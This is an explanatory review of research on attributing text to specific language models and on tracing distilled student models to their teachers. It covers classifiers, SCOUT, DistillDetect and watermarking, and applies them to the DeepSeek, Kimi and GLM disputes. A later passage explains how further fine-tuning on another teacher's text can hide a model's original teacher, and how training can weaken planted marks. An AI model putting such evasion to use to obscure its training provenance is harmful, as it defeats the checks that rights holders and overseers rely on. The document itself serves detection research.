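Word choice is enough to identify most responses. The classifier still identified the right chat model 88.9% of the time after the punctuation was removed and the words were shuffled. Shuffling the letters, which destroys the words, lowered accuracy to 39.1%. Sun and colleagues describe this as approaching chance, but it is nearly double chance, perhaps because a shuffled response keeps its length.

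Layout is a weaker signal. When a placeholder replaced all the words, leaving only markdown features such as bold type, headers, lists and code blocks, the classifier still identified the chat model 73.1% of the time. Claude often used no bold type or headers, whereas ChatGPT tended to put the key point of each numbered item in bold. Base models mostly write plain text, so markdown did little to help identify them. Accuracy for the instruction-tuned models was still 91.4% when the prompts asked for plain text, and 93.0% when they asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words.

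Accuracy stayed above 91% when GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrased or translated the chat models' responses. Sun and colleagues infer that the meaning of the words matters more than the exact choice of words. That goes a bit far, because rewriting can preserve features of style. A paraphrase can keep a response's length and the order of its points, and a translation into Chinese can keep a habit such as writing "according to the text". A one-paragraph summary removes more of these features, so the 58.1% accuracy on summaries is probably a better guide to how much the models differ in content.

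Newer models show much the same pattern. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) compared eight models, each from a different family, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, using a simple classifier and only 799 prompts. The classifier identified the family 80.1% of the time from words and short runs of characters, 52.4% from length, layout, punctuation and repetition, and 81.4% from all the features together. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

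Subject matter makes it harder to identify which model family wrote a text. Accuracy was 66.0% with embeddings alone, but rose to 83.8% when the researchers averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers to a prompt and subtracted that average from each one. The subtraction removes what the answers share, such as their topic, and leaves what is particular to each model. It requires every candidate model's answer to the same prompt, which someone with only a single text doesn't have.

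### The phrases that give a model away

A fine-tuned embedding model gives no explanation of its choices. Sun and colleagues therefore also trained a simpler classifier on the frequencies of single words and word pairs, giving more weight to terms that appear in few responses. If x_j is the weighted frequency of term j, the score for model k is

s_k = b_k + Σ w_jk x_j, summed over all terms,

and the probability of model k is

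P(k) = exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_m), summed over all candidates m.

Training sets the weights w and the constants b. A large positive weight for a model means that the term is typical of that model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each "certainly" adds 2 to ChatGPT's score and nothing to Claude's. If the two scores are otherwise equal, one "certainly" raises the probability that ChatGPT wrote the text from 50% to 88%.

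This classifier named the right chat model 85.5% of the time, and anyone can read its weights. ChatGPT's most typical terms included "certainly", "such as" and "overall". Claude's included "here", "according to" and "based on", partly because Claude often referred back to a passage in the prompt. Among the smaller models, Llama introduced examples with "including", and Gemma often used "let me" and "know if", as in "let me know if you have any questions". Claude also used the common words "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less than the other four models.

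Few of these terms relate to a particular subject. They open an answer, introduce an example or close a discussion, so they recur across thousands of responses. Like the "Overall" paragraph, they are therefore the kind of text a student learns fastest. Many appear at the very start of a response, and the full classifier could identify the chat model about half the time from the first token alone.

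Such phrases go out of date. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had several leading models explain how they recognised AI-written stories, news articles and opinion pieces. According to these explanations, GPT models now hedge their claims, point out gaps in the evidence and omit the comma before "and" in a list. Claude's writing has dry humour, quiet endings and spaces around its dashes, while Gemini stacks up adjectives and gives invented people the same few names. None of these traits resembles those on the 2025 list, but that may partly be because the kinds of text differ, since a short story is unlikely to open with "Certainly!"

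### Families and individual models

*From Text to Source* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2023) found before Sun and colleagues that a model's family is easier to identify than the model itself. The researchers had several dozen open models continue the first ten words of web pages, then trained a classifier to label the results. Its F1 score, which falls when the classifier misses a label's texts or applies the label wrongly, was 37% for 12 labels (11 families plus human writers) but only 17.7% for 44 separate labels. The classifier mostly confused models of the same family, especially neighbouring sizes. These scores are far below those of Sun and colleagues, but the classifier had to distinguish many more candidates, most of them base models, with only 800 training texts for each model.

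In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to separate one model's text from human writing, using counts of short runs of words, characters and grammatical categories. They then tested each classifier on other machine text. The share it caught fell by an average of 1 percentage point when the text came from the same model family but covered a different kind of subject, and by 62 points when the text came from a different family but covered familiar subjects.

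Some model families are more uniform than others. McGovern and colleagues compared how often each model used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech with how often people do, using a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical. Three sizes of LLaMA scored between 0.053 and 0.056, while Meta's older OPT models ranged from 0.048 to 0.162. Fine-tuning a model for chat also changed its fingerprint but not its architecture, so the researchers suspected that fingerprints come from the training data.

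Classifiers still identify a model's family more reliably than the exact model. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) prompted 16 open models with near-empty openers such as "Actually," without the usual markers that indicate a conversation. A simple classifier using embeddings of the outputs identified the right family 80.4% of the time and the exact model 49.6% of the time. It therefore chose the wrong model in nearly two out of five cases where it had the right family, mostly because it confused different sizes of related models.

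The family figure is less impressive than it looks because seven of the 16 models belonged to the Qwen family, so always answering "Qwen" would score about 44%. The classifier could also use subject matter rather than style, because the prompts left the topic open. More than half of what OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models wrote was programming or mathematics, while Llama tended towards literature and psychology.

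Desai and colleagues gave five leading models one text at a time and asked which model had written it, with no list of candidates and no examples to compare. The texts came from 34 models by 11 developers. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, naming the right developer 59.9% of the time, the right family 41.0% and the exact model 10.7%. It recognised the developer of 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but only 35.1% of those from the other eight companies.

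### New versions, new subjects and rewriting

A source classifier will soon have to identify text from models released after it was trained. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well classifiers do this for five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). They trained several classifiers on one version from each family, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and tested them on three later versions. They also tested the effect of switching from news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews to patents and forum questions, with a differently worded prompt. All the texts were continuous prose of about 90 to 220 words, so the classifiers couldn't use headings or lists as clues.

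The table compares Sun and colleagues' method with ATLAS, which Ko and colleagues designed for this purpose. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Test texts | Method of Sun and colleagues | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Same versions and kinds of text | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New kinds of text | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| New versions | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| Both new | 65.3% | 74.3% |

The older method's score fell by less than five points on an unfamiliar kind of text, but by almost 28 on new model versions. The 99.6% in the first row, the kind of figure papers tend to highlight, applies only until someone releases a new model.

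ATLAS is more robust because it adapts one language model separately to each family's text instead of learning to choose between families directly. It then checks which adapted version gives the highest probabilities to the tokens of an unknown text. It also caps the influence of any single token, so one word such as "certainly" can't determine the result. With both kinds of change, it still misidentifies about a quarter of texts.

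Leading models have the same trouble with new versions when used as classifiers. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same developer instead, presumably because its training data contained many examples of the older model and few or none of the newer one.

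Rewriting a text can lower a classifier's accuracy even more than a new version of the model does. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), a word-frequency classifier identified which of seven models had written a passage 98.7% of the time. Accuracy was still 96.7% after the passages were translated into another language and back, but it fell to 53.1% after a paraphrase and to 29.0% after a rewrite in a different style, about twice what guessing would achieve.

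These results seem to contradict the 91.4% that Sun and colleagues reported for paraphrases. The likely explanation is that they trained a new classifier on paraphrased responses, whereas the word-frequency classifier was trained on the original passages. So a paraphrase still contains plenty of evidence about its source, but in features that a classifier trained on original text doesn't use. To recover that evidence, someone would need to know how the suspect text was rewritten and have examples of each candidate's text after the same kind of rewriting.

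Classifiers lose more accuracy when several kinds of clue are removed at once than when only one is. Modarres and colleagues had a language model paraphrase whole responses, which lowered their classifier's accuracy at distinguishing eight model families from 81.4% to 71.9%. When they also removed the opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation, accuracy fell to 55.9%, still more than four times the rate for guessing.

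### What students inherit

Sun and colleagues also ran two small experiments on distillation, using their classifier to measure the effect. For the first, they fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues written by ChatGPT. Before fine-tuning, a classifier could tell the two models apart 96.5% of the time. Afterwards it could do so only 59.8% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. Measured from 50%, the classifier lost about four fifths of its advantage:

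(96.5 − 59.8) / (96.5 − 50) = 79%.

Two models from different companies, with different pretraining data, had come to write almost alike because they had the same teacher.

In the other experiment, Sun and colleagues kept the student fixed and changed the teacher. They had the instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma answer the UltraChat prompts, then fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen2.5 7B base model on each set of answers. A classifier could tell the two students apart 98.9% of the time, nearly as often as the two teachers could be told apart (99.9%).

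Most of the 98.9% accuracy probably comes from the teachers' text rather than from chance differences between training runs. Modarres and colleagues do cite work in which models were distinguishable although they differed only in their random starting weights or the order of their data. Sun and colleagues didn't check for this by training two copies of one base model on the same teacher's answers. But in their first experiment the runs differed in the base model as well, and the resulting models were still hard to tell apart.

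Together, the experiments are good evidence that a student's recognisable style comes mainly from its fine-tuning data, at least for small models and a single round of supervised fine-tuning. They don't show whether a classifier would mistake a student for its teacher, since two students can differ from each other in the same way their teachers do and still both sound a little like Qwen.

Modarres and colleagues compared teacher models with smaller students that developers had distilled from them. A classifier could tell Llama 3.1 8B from its 4B student 74.6% of the time, and Gemma 2 27B from Gemma 2 2B 77.9% of the time. It could tell a Mistral model from its student 99.6% of the time, which suggests that something besides distillation, perhaps different later training, had set those two apart.

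### Why a nearest match is not a parent

If student models inherit recognizable traits from their teachers, a classifier might identify a model's teacher even if it was never trained on that model's text. Sun and colleagues tried a version of this, though they claimed only to measure similarity. They added Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of synthetic text, to their five chat models. They then left out each of the six models in turn, trained a classifier on the other five, and recorded how it labelled the missing model's responses.

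With Grok left out, the classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. When the other models were left out in turn, it also tended to assign Claude's and Gemini's responses to ChatGPT. It assigned 55.9% of ChatGPT's responses and 76.0% of DeepSeek's to Phi-4, and most of Phi-4's to ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

In some of these matches, the model can't have learned from the one it was matched to. The version of GPT-4o in the experiment dates from August 2024, and Phi-4 came out that December, so OpenAI can't have trained that version on Phi-4's text. A match doesn't show which model learned from the other. If Phi-4 learned from ChatGPT's text, a classifier trained without ChatGPT's text will match ChatGPT to Phi-4, its student. Two models can also resemble each other because both learned from a third, or from web pages full of ChatGPT's answers.

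The formula for P(k) above adds to the problem because it depends only on the differences between scores. If ChatGPT scores 6 for some text and the other four candidates score 4 each, ChatGPT's probability is 65%. It is also 65% if ChatGPT scores −6 and the others −8, although all five now fit the text poorly. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, the classifier can give a fairly high probability to a listed model that fits poorly when an unlisted model wrote the text.

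ChatGPT may have been one of Grok's teachers. Desai and colleagues note that Elon Musk, who founded Grok's developer xAI, testified in 2026 that the company had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. The 82.8% result is consistent with that testimony, but the same test also pointed to ChatGPT for Claude and Gemini, so it couldn't have singled out Grok as a distilled model.

A classifier that can return no label avoids some of this. Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025), who work for Copyleaks, a company that sells AI-text detection, combined three classifiers in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*. They trained the classifiers on text from Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI models, and accepted a label only when all three agreed. The three disagreed about 1% of the time on new text from those four families and 99.3% of the time on text from Phi-4. Sun and colleagues' classifier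 had to match Phi-4 to one of its candidates, while this one mostly gave no match. The two studies used different candidates and prompts, so their results don't conflict, but they show how much the answer depends on whether "none of these" is an option.

Removing the list of candidates doesn't solve the problem either. In Desai and colleagues' test, the leading models could name any model, yet they often credited texts from lesser-known ones to Anthropic or OpenAI. GPT-6.1 Sol almost never named any of the eight smaller developers correctly. When Desai and colleagues examined the reasons the models gave, they found that most open-model texts credited to Claude showed few of Claude's distinctive traits. The models had apparently failed to identify the source and defaulted to a familiar name.

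## Methods for tracing a student model to its teacher

Someone who suspects that a company trained its model on Claude's answers usually knows which model wrote the text they are examining, and wants to identify the model whose text it learned from. Researchers call this teacher attribution, and three methods from 2025 and 2026 attempt it. The two newer ones are very accurate under favourable conditions, but their results depend on which candidate teachers the investigator lists and can change after a modest amount of further fine-tuning.

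A student's writing mixes habits from its base model's pretraining with habits from the teacher's text, and later training may alter both. A student may also have more than one teacher. The instruction data for Dream-7B, one of the models that Jang and colleagues examined, included answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As with source classifiers, the candidate teachers may have learned from each other's text, and the true teacher may not be among them.

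Some students are easy to trace. Ko and colleagues ran ATLAS, their source classifier, on students with known teachers. It assigned two students trained on GPT's text to GPT, one built on Qwen3-8B and the other on Llama 3.1 8B. ATLAS also picks the nearest model family for models whose developers have disclosed no teacher, but Ko and colleagues claim only a resemblance in those cases.

Comparing texts is a poor way to identify a student's teacher. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, each on text from one of five larger models, and tried to identify each copy's teacher. On science questions, the answers of a student of Llama 3 8B had a slightly higher word-count similarity to those of Llama 3 70B (0.56) than to its own teacher's (0.54). Choosing the teacher that assigned the highest probability to the student's text also failed. Gemma 2,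 for example, assigned low probabilities to its own student's summaries.

### Part-of-speech patterns

Wadhwa and colleagues had more success with grammar. They labelled each word in the teachers' outputs with its part of speech and found the 50 most common runs of four labels. For each text, they recorded which of the 50 runs it contained. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the teacher from these records and tested it on the students' outputs.

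The method needs only text from the student and from each candidate teacher, and it names one candidate for each text. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of two classifiers that use the words themselves. One counts runs of one to four words, and the other is BERT, an older language model.

| Student's task | Part-of-speech patterns | Word runs | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 60 | 58 | 46 |
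| Summarising medical papers | 71 | 68 | 55 |
| Summarising film reviews | 54 | 44 | 40 |
| Everyday knowledge questions | 69 | 56 | 44 |
| Science questions | 51 | 48 | 38 |
| Questions about how quantities relate | 59 | 50 | 35 |
| General instructions | 55 | 56 | 51 |
| (Guessing) | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Grammar was better than word runs for identifying the teacher on six of the seven tasks, though by three points or less on three of them. Word runs were slightly better on general instructions, the task closest to training a chat assistant. So a student inherits both its teacher's grammar and its phrasing, and grammar is somewhat more useful for tracing the student to its teacher.

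Even on its best task, the classifier was wrong about 29% of the time. Every student was a copy of GPT-2, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with different base models. The classifier also has no "none of these" option. Wadhwa and colleagues call the practical implications of their accuracies "a bit unclear", which seems fair.

### Comparing a student with an earlier checkpoint

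*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents DistillDetect, a method that requires a checkpoint of the student saved before the suspected distillation. It measures how much more probable each candidate teacher's text is under the current student than under that checkpoint.

Let ℓ_S be the student's average loss per token on a candidate's response, and ℓ_R the earlier checkpoint's loss on the same response. The candidate's score for that prompt is

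score = ℓ_R − ℓ_S.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student's loss is 0.9 on candidate A's responses and 0.7 on B's. These losses alone suggest that B is the teacher. But the earlier checkpoint's loss was 1.3 on A's responses and 0.8 on B's, so the scores, which are the drops in loss, are 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B. Training moved the student much further towards A, while B's text was already easy to predict before that training.

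The investigator needs token probabilities from both versions of the student, but only text from the candidate teachers. The method ranks the candidates and, with a threshold, can also indicate that none stands out.

In a controlled test, Rawat and colleagues trained four small models on mathematics answers from three teachers, using two sets of prompts, and kept the 19 students that improved at mathematics. DistillDetect identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19, while using the student's probabilities without the earlier checkpoint identified it for only two. DistillDetect was also right for all 19 when the researchers tested with programming prompts instead of mathematics. In a separate run, 32 training examples were enough to rank the true teacher first.

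The researchers then tested DistillDetect on seven publicly released students of R1, six from DeepSeek and one from another group. Among ten candidate teachers, including o1, o3 and two versions of Claude Opus, it ranked R1 first for all seven students on both sets of mathematics prompts. When it had only R1's final answers, without the reasoning traces, it identified R1 for none of them. On one prompt set, R1's responses averaged about 3,600 words with the trace and 225 without it. The students had learned to begin with long reasoning, so a final answer alone presumably looked nothing like the text they were trained on.

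That is a serious limitation, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer show their models' full reasoning. It matters less if the student's developer also had only final answers to train on. Seven of the 19 controlled students learned from Llama 3.3 70B, which writes no separate reasoning trace, and DistillDetect ranked their teacher correctly every time.

Ranking a teacher first is easier than showing that distillation took place, because one candidate always comes first. Rawat and colleagues counted distillation as detected only if the top candidate's margin over the runner-up exceeded a threshold by a statistically significant amount on both prompt sets. By this standard, DistillDetect detected all 12 students of GPT-OSS and Qwen but only one of the seven students of Llama. It produced no false positives when the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, as long as they had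 set the threshold using other students of that teacher. When they set it without such students, DistillDetect wrongly accepted another candidate in five of 19 cases. The size of the margin depends mostly on the teacher, so a threshold that suits one teacher may not suit another.

The choice of earlier checkpoint affects whether the teacher can be identified. For an instruction-tuned Llama student that had learned from GPT-OSS, using another instruction-tuned Llama as the reference worked, but using a base Llama failed completely. A checkpoint that has already learned from the teacher is also of little use. When Jang and colleagues used such checkpoints to test models that had been trained further after distillation from R1, DistillDetect identified R1 for only three of 12 models on mathematics prompts, because it was measuring the later training instead.

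Some models have no suitable checkpoint. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, from 2019, as a substitute. R1 and QwQ ranked highest, but the researchers call any conclusion from this highly uncertain.

Unusual instructions to the teacher can also hide its style. Llama 3.3 70B normally divides a mathematics solution into steps with headings. When a special prompt changed that format, DistillDetect identified Llama as the teacher of only two of four students. This rose to three when each candidate teacher was shown a few of the student's answers before its responses were collected. Nobody knows which model the method would pick if one teacher wrote the training text and another paraphrased it.

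Rawat and colleagues also found a marker specific to OpenAI's o1 and o3, which use unusually many characters outside ASCII, the basic 128-character set. They measured models' loss on o1's text as written and with each special character replaced by a code. The replacement raised the loss of four o1 students by 0.057 to 0.073 relative to their earlier checkpoints. Among nine models that had probably not learned from o1, the largest increase was 0.037. The researchers treat the marker as a cue to use alongside other evidence because they tested it on only 100 prompts from a single set.

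### How SCOUT measures unusual closeness

Jang and colleagues designed SCOUT for an outside investigator who has neither the student's token probabilities nor an earlier checkpoint. Like Wadhwa and colleagues' method, it uses parts of speech and needs only text. The investigator sends the same prompts to the student and to every candidate teacher.

SCOUT takes the first 2,000 characters of each response and counts its runs of three, four and five parts of speech. It averages each candidate's counts over all the prompts to get a profile. It then discards the 15% of patterns whose frequency varies least between candidates, since a pattern they all use equally often can't distinguish them.

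The remaining patterns reflect recognisable habits. On mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B often writes "let me" followed by a verb, while GPT-OSS drops subjects and articles, as in "Need third" or "Thus answer". Their students use the same forms with new words, as when a student of Qwen3-8B wrote "Let me recall" and a student of GPT-OSS wrote "Done computation". The software that labels parts of speech makes mistakes, such as treating "Compute" at the start of a sentence as a proper noun. Consistent mistakes do little harm, because the same construction gets the same wrong label in the teacher's text and the student's.

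To compare a student S with a candidate T, SCOUT calculates the average distance

D(S, T) = average over prompts of [1 − cos(student's counts, T's profile)],

where cos is the cosine similarity. It is 1 if the two sets of counts have the same proportions and 0 if they share no pattern.

These distances aren't directly comparable, because some candidates write in a way that is close to everyone else's. SCOUT therefore also measures how far the other candidates are from T's profile. Their average distance, E(T), is the distance to expect from a model with no special connection to T. Subtracting it is called centring. SCOUT then scales the result by dividing by σ(T), the spread (standard deviation) of the other candidates' distances:

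Z(S, T) = (D(S, T) − E(T)) / σ(T).

A low Z means that the student is closer to T than other models usually are. Here is an invented example with two candidates:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Student's distance | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Expected distance | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Spread | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Z | −2.0 | −0.5 |

Almost every model is closer to B than to A, including the student. But the student is much closer to A than expected, so SCOUT identifies A as the teacher.

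### When SCOUT names no teacher

If the true teacher might be missing from the list, SCOUT computes the gap between the lowest Z and the next lowest. In the example, the gap is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5, so SCOUT would accept A with a threshold of 1.0 but abstain with a threshold of 2.0. SCOUT sets the threshold by testing students with known teachers, once with the teacher on the list and once with it removed. As in DistillDetect, acceptance also requires statistical significance and agreement between two sets of prompts.

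When a tracing method names no teacher, it means only that no candidate stands out. One candidate may still have supplied training text at an earlier stage, or two may resemble the student about equally.

Acceptance is also ambiguous. Like the source classifiers in the previous section, SCOUT's rule uses only differences between scores, so it can accept a candidate even when the student is further from that candidate than other models are. Requiring the winning Z to be low too would help, but it still couldn't distinguish a teacher from one of its close relatives.

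### Tests on known students

Jang and colleagues first tested SCOUT on 12 public models descended from two of DeepSeek's R1 students, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Other groups had made these models by training the students further, mostly with reinforcement learning. Each method had to choose one of ten candidate teachers. The table shows how many of the 12 models each method assigned to R1, using two sets of mathematics prompts and two of conversation prompts.

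| Method | OpenMathInstruct | s1 | OASST1 | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistillDetect, with a checkpoint from before distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Part-of-speech classifier of Wadhwa and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Solar Pro 4, a language model used as a judge of style | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| SCOUT without centring and scaling | 12 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

On mathematics prompts, even a general-purpose language model could match the students to R1 by their style. Every method except SCOUT failed on conversation prompts, and the fourth row shows that SCOUT depends on its corrections there.

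Collecting more responses doesn't correct a method's consistent bias. On OASST1, the part-of-speech classifier chose R1 for 25% of individual prompts, above the 10% expected from guessing. But another candidate ranked above R1 for 11 of the 12 models, so more responses would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. SCOUT identified R1 for an average of 11.7 of the 12 models with only five prompts from Dolly.

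The result is impressive, but the 12 successes involve a single teacher and two parent models, so they are not independent. Two of the models had also trained on R1's responses a second time. As a check, Jang and colleagues tested the two Qwen models from which DeepSeek had made the students. SCOUT assigned neither to R1, which counted as correct, but without the option to abstain it had to name another candidate.

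I would be more cautious about the 15% of patterns that SCOUT discards. The method also identified all 12 models on every prompt set when it discarded 10%, but at 25% it identified only one of the 12 on OASST1, and at 5% it identified five. Jang and colleagues describe 10% to 15% as a stable region, and several of their experiments support this, but the range is narrow and may not apply to a new list of candidates.

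In the tests that allowed abstention, the researchers audited students straight after distillation, using a list of four candidate teachers. SCOUT identified the right teacher for 18 of 19 mathematics students and 15 of 19 conversation students, and accepted no candidate when the researchers removed the true teacher from the list. DistillDetect identified the right teacher for 11 mathematics students and 13 conversation students. With the true teacher removed, it wrongly accepted a candidate for at least three and five students, respectively. Rawat and colleagues had reported slightly better figures for DistillDetect on mathematics, with 13 detections.

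The absence of false acceptances among 38 students is encouraging, but even if the students are treated as independent, it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, which is high for an accusation of misconduct. The test also left three candidates from other model families on the list, none of them closely related to the missing teacher. Discarding 25% of the patterns instead of 15% would have caused 13 to 19 false acceptances among the 19 mathematics students, depending on how the researchers set the threshold.

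SCOUT's accuracy also depends on its threshold. When Jang and colleagues set the threshold without using any students of the teacher in question, SCOUT's correct decisions on individual mathematics prompt sets fell from 74 to 58 out of 76. It still avoided false acceptances of whole models because the two prompt sets did not yield the same wrong candidate.

Response length and sampling settings don't explain SCOUT's success. Counting the characters in responses correctly identified the teacher for every student of GPT-OSS but for none of Qwen's. When all three teachers wrote new training text with the same sampling settings, each of the 19 new students still moved most towards its own teacher's grammar.

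### Sibling models and later fine-tuning

SCOUT is less accurate when the candidates include models that share a teacher with the student. Jang and colleagues tested each of the seven R1 students that Rawat and colleagues had used, adding the other six to the original ten candidates. SCOUT had chosen R1 for all seven students from the original list. From the longer list, it chose R1 for only one student, while DistillDetect, which could still compare each student with its earlier checkpoint, chose R1 for six.

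Two small students of R1 would plausibly resemble each other more than either resembles R1. Adding the siblings also lowers the expected distance to R1, so being close to R1 is no longer unusual. This lower expected distance can't be the main cause, because SCOUT did just as badly without centring and scaling.

Leaving the siblings out would give the right answer here, but an investigator wouldn't know in advance to do so. Anyone can download R1's students and train a new model on their text instead of R1's. A model's text alone may therefore support a claim that its training data descend from R1, but not that its developer queried R1.

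Further supervised fine-tuning causes a different problem. Jang and colleagues took students whose teacher was known and trained them on 800 responses from a second teacher. The table shows how many of the 36 resulting models SCOUT assigned to the second teacher at different points.

| Responses from the second teacher | Models assigned to it |
|---|---|
| 40 | 16 |
| 80 | 29 |
| 120 | 33 |
| 200 | 36 |

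None of the 18 comparison models, which received more text from their first teacher, switched. The researchers then repeated the experiment on 18 models with 1,000 new responses, but removed the second teacher from the list. At the end of training, SCOUT identified the first teacher for six of the 18, the number expected from guessing among three candidates. DistillDetect also failed, assigning 14 of the 18 to the second teacher even though it used a checkpoint from before both rounds.

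A company could therefore hide one teacher by fine-tuning on a few hundred responses from another, perhaps one whose terms allow it. The effect on accuracy depends on the second teacher. Switching to a stronger one raised accuracy on two mathematics tests by about 14 percentage points, while switching to a weaker one lowered it by 11 points on one test and 14 on the other. The first round used only about 1,000 responses, so a model trained on far more of its first teacher's text might take longer to redirect. Reinforcement learning had not hidden R1's signature in the 12 public models, and Jang and colleagues followed teachers' signatures through successive stages of training, as a later section describes.

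They prove a limit for any method that sees only a model's current outputs. Suppose a model has one of two equally likely training histories, and let TV be the total variation distance between the outputs that the two histories would produce. It is 0 if the outputs would have identical probabilities and 1 if they would never overlap. The method can be right at most

(1 + TV) / 2

of the time. If TV is 0.2, the limit is 60%, however clever the method. The proof doesn't show that later fine-tuning makes two histories this similar, but it explains why failing to detect a teacher can't clear a developer.

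### Planted fingerprints

A provider can plant a mark in its model's text and later test for it in a suspected student. In the usual scheme, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half at each step, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Marked text therefore has more green tokens than ordinary text, which is about half green. *TextSeal* (2026) calls a mark "radioactive" if a student trained on the text inherits the bias. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues use a small stand-in for the unknown student to choose a bias that students will learn readily, which makes the mark easier to detect for the same loss of text quality. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a detector flagged about 80% of texts from students of marked teachers, compared with under 1.5% from students of unmarked ones. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026),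 Sun, Chen and colleagues instead put the mark in the way a model's concluding sentences relate ideas to each other, and a student inherited it when only 5% of its training text came from the marked subject area. Such tests don't require a list of rival teachers, and the provider can limit the rate of false alarms in advance. But they detect only the provider's own mark, they can't help with text collected before the marking began, and Rawat and colleagues cite evidence that later training can weaken or remove the mark. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced that future Claude models would mark their text to comply with the EU AI Act. It describes the mark as a way to estimate the likelihood that Claude helped write a text, which is different from testing whether another model trained on that text.

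## Style as evidence in the DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM disputes

Researchers have tested tracing methods mostly on student models whose teachers they already knew. In the public disputes over DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.AI (which makes GLM), outsiders don't know which teachers, if any, were used, because none of the three companies has disclosed all its training text. Accusers have pointed to writing that resembles an American model's and to answers in which a model calls itself Claude or ChatGPT. Both are weaker evidence than they look, and the more serious accusations rely on account records instead.

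### DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's style

In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1, Copyleaks (2025) announced that 74.2% of R1's texts matched OpenAI's style, and said this indicated that DeepSeek may have relied on OpenAI's model in training. The company used a method from its own researchers, Bitton and colleagues, which labels a text only if three classifiers all assign it to the same one of four model families (Claude, Gemini, Llama or OpenAI).

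A unanimous vote guards against errors peculiar to one classifier. For illustration, if each classifier wrongly attributed 10% of Claude's texts to OpenAI and their mistakes were independent, all three would make this mistake on one text in a thousand. But the vote can't correct a mistake that all three share, and all three chose from the same four families, which didn't include Qwen, Mistral or DeepSeek's own earlier models. A match with OpenAI therefore means that R1 writes more like OpenAI's models than like the other three families. That could happen if DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, on web pages full of ChatGPT's answers, or on text from another model that had learned from ChatGPT.

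Copyleaks reported a false-positive rate of 0.04%, but that figure measures errors in identifying who wrote a text. R1 wrote every text in this test, so all the OpenAI labels were wrong as claims about authorship. Copyleaks instead treated them as evidence about R1's training, and the 0.04% doesn't measure how often that kind of inference fails. Measuring that would require many models with known teachers, including some that never learned from OpenAI's text. Copyleaks also suggested that unauthorised distillation may have misled investors and contributed to Nvidia's $593 billion loss in a single day, but a style match is weak evidence for that.

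Copyleaks used Microsoft's Phi-4 as a contrast. The three classifiers disagreed on 99.3% of its texts, and Copyleaks concluded that Phi-4 resembled no known model, which it said confirmed that Phi-4 was trained independently. Yet Sun and colleagues' classifier, which had to assign every text to one of its candidate models, matched most of Phi-4's texts to ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

The disagreement rate suggests how both results could be right. If three classifiers each picked one of four families at random, they would all agree on

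4 × (1/4)³ = 1/16

of the texts, or about 6%. On Phi-4, they agreed on only 0.7%. So if each classifier had to pick a family, they weren't guessing at random but leaning in different directions. One may have placed Phi-4 near OpenAI's models while another placed it near Llama. That would be a conflict about which model Phi-4 resembles, which is different from resembling none.

Nor does the lack of a match confirm independent training, since some language model must have written Phi-4's synthetic training text.

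Copyleaks may still have been right about DeepSeek, although its method couldn't establish it. In a September 2026 advisory, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI stated that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to train R1 and V3 on the outputs of American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*).

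### Models that give the wrong name

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, and users soon posted screenshots in which it introduced itself as Claude. Others reported the same of GLM 5.2. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi collected reactions to K3, including one user's estimate that it called itself Claude in one answer out of ten. When researchers asked the models directly on July 17, K3 said it was Claude four times out of ten, while GLM gave its own name every time. When they repeated the test on July 20, K3 never named Claude in 40 answers. The researchers suspect that Moonshot had fixed the problem on its servers.

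Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked K3 and several Qwen and GPT models to identify themselves. K3 gave its name as Claude in 7 of 48 answers, and the other models never did. Most of K3's wrong answers came from a single phrasing of the question, so they are weaker evidence than seven independent errors would be.

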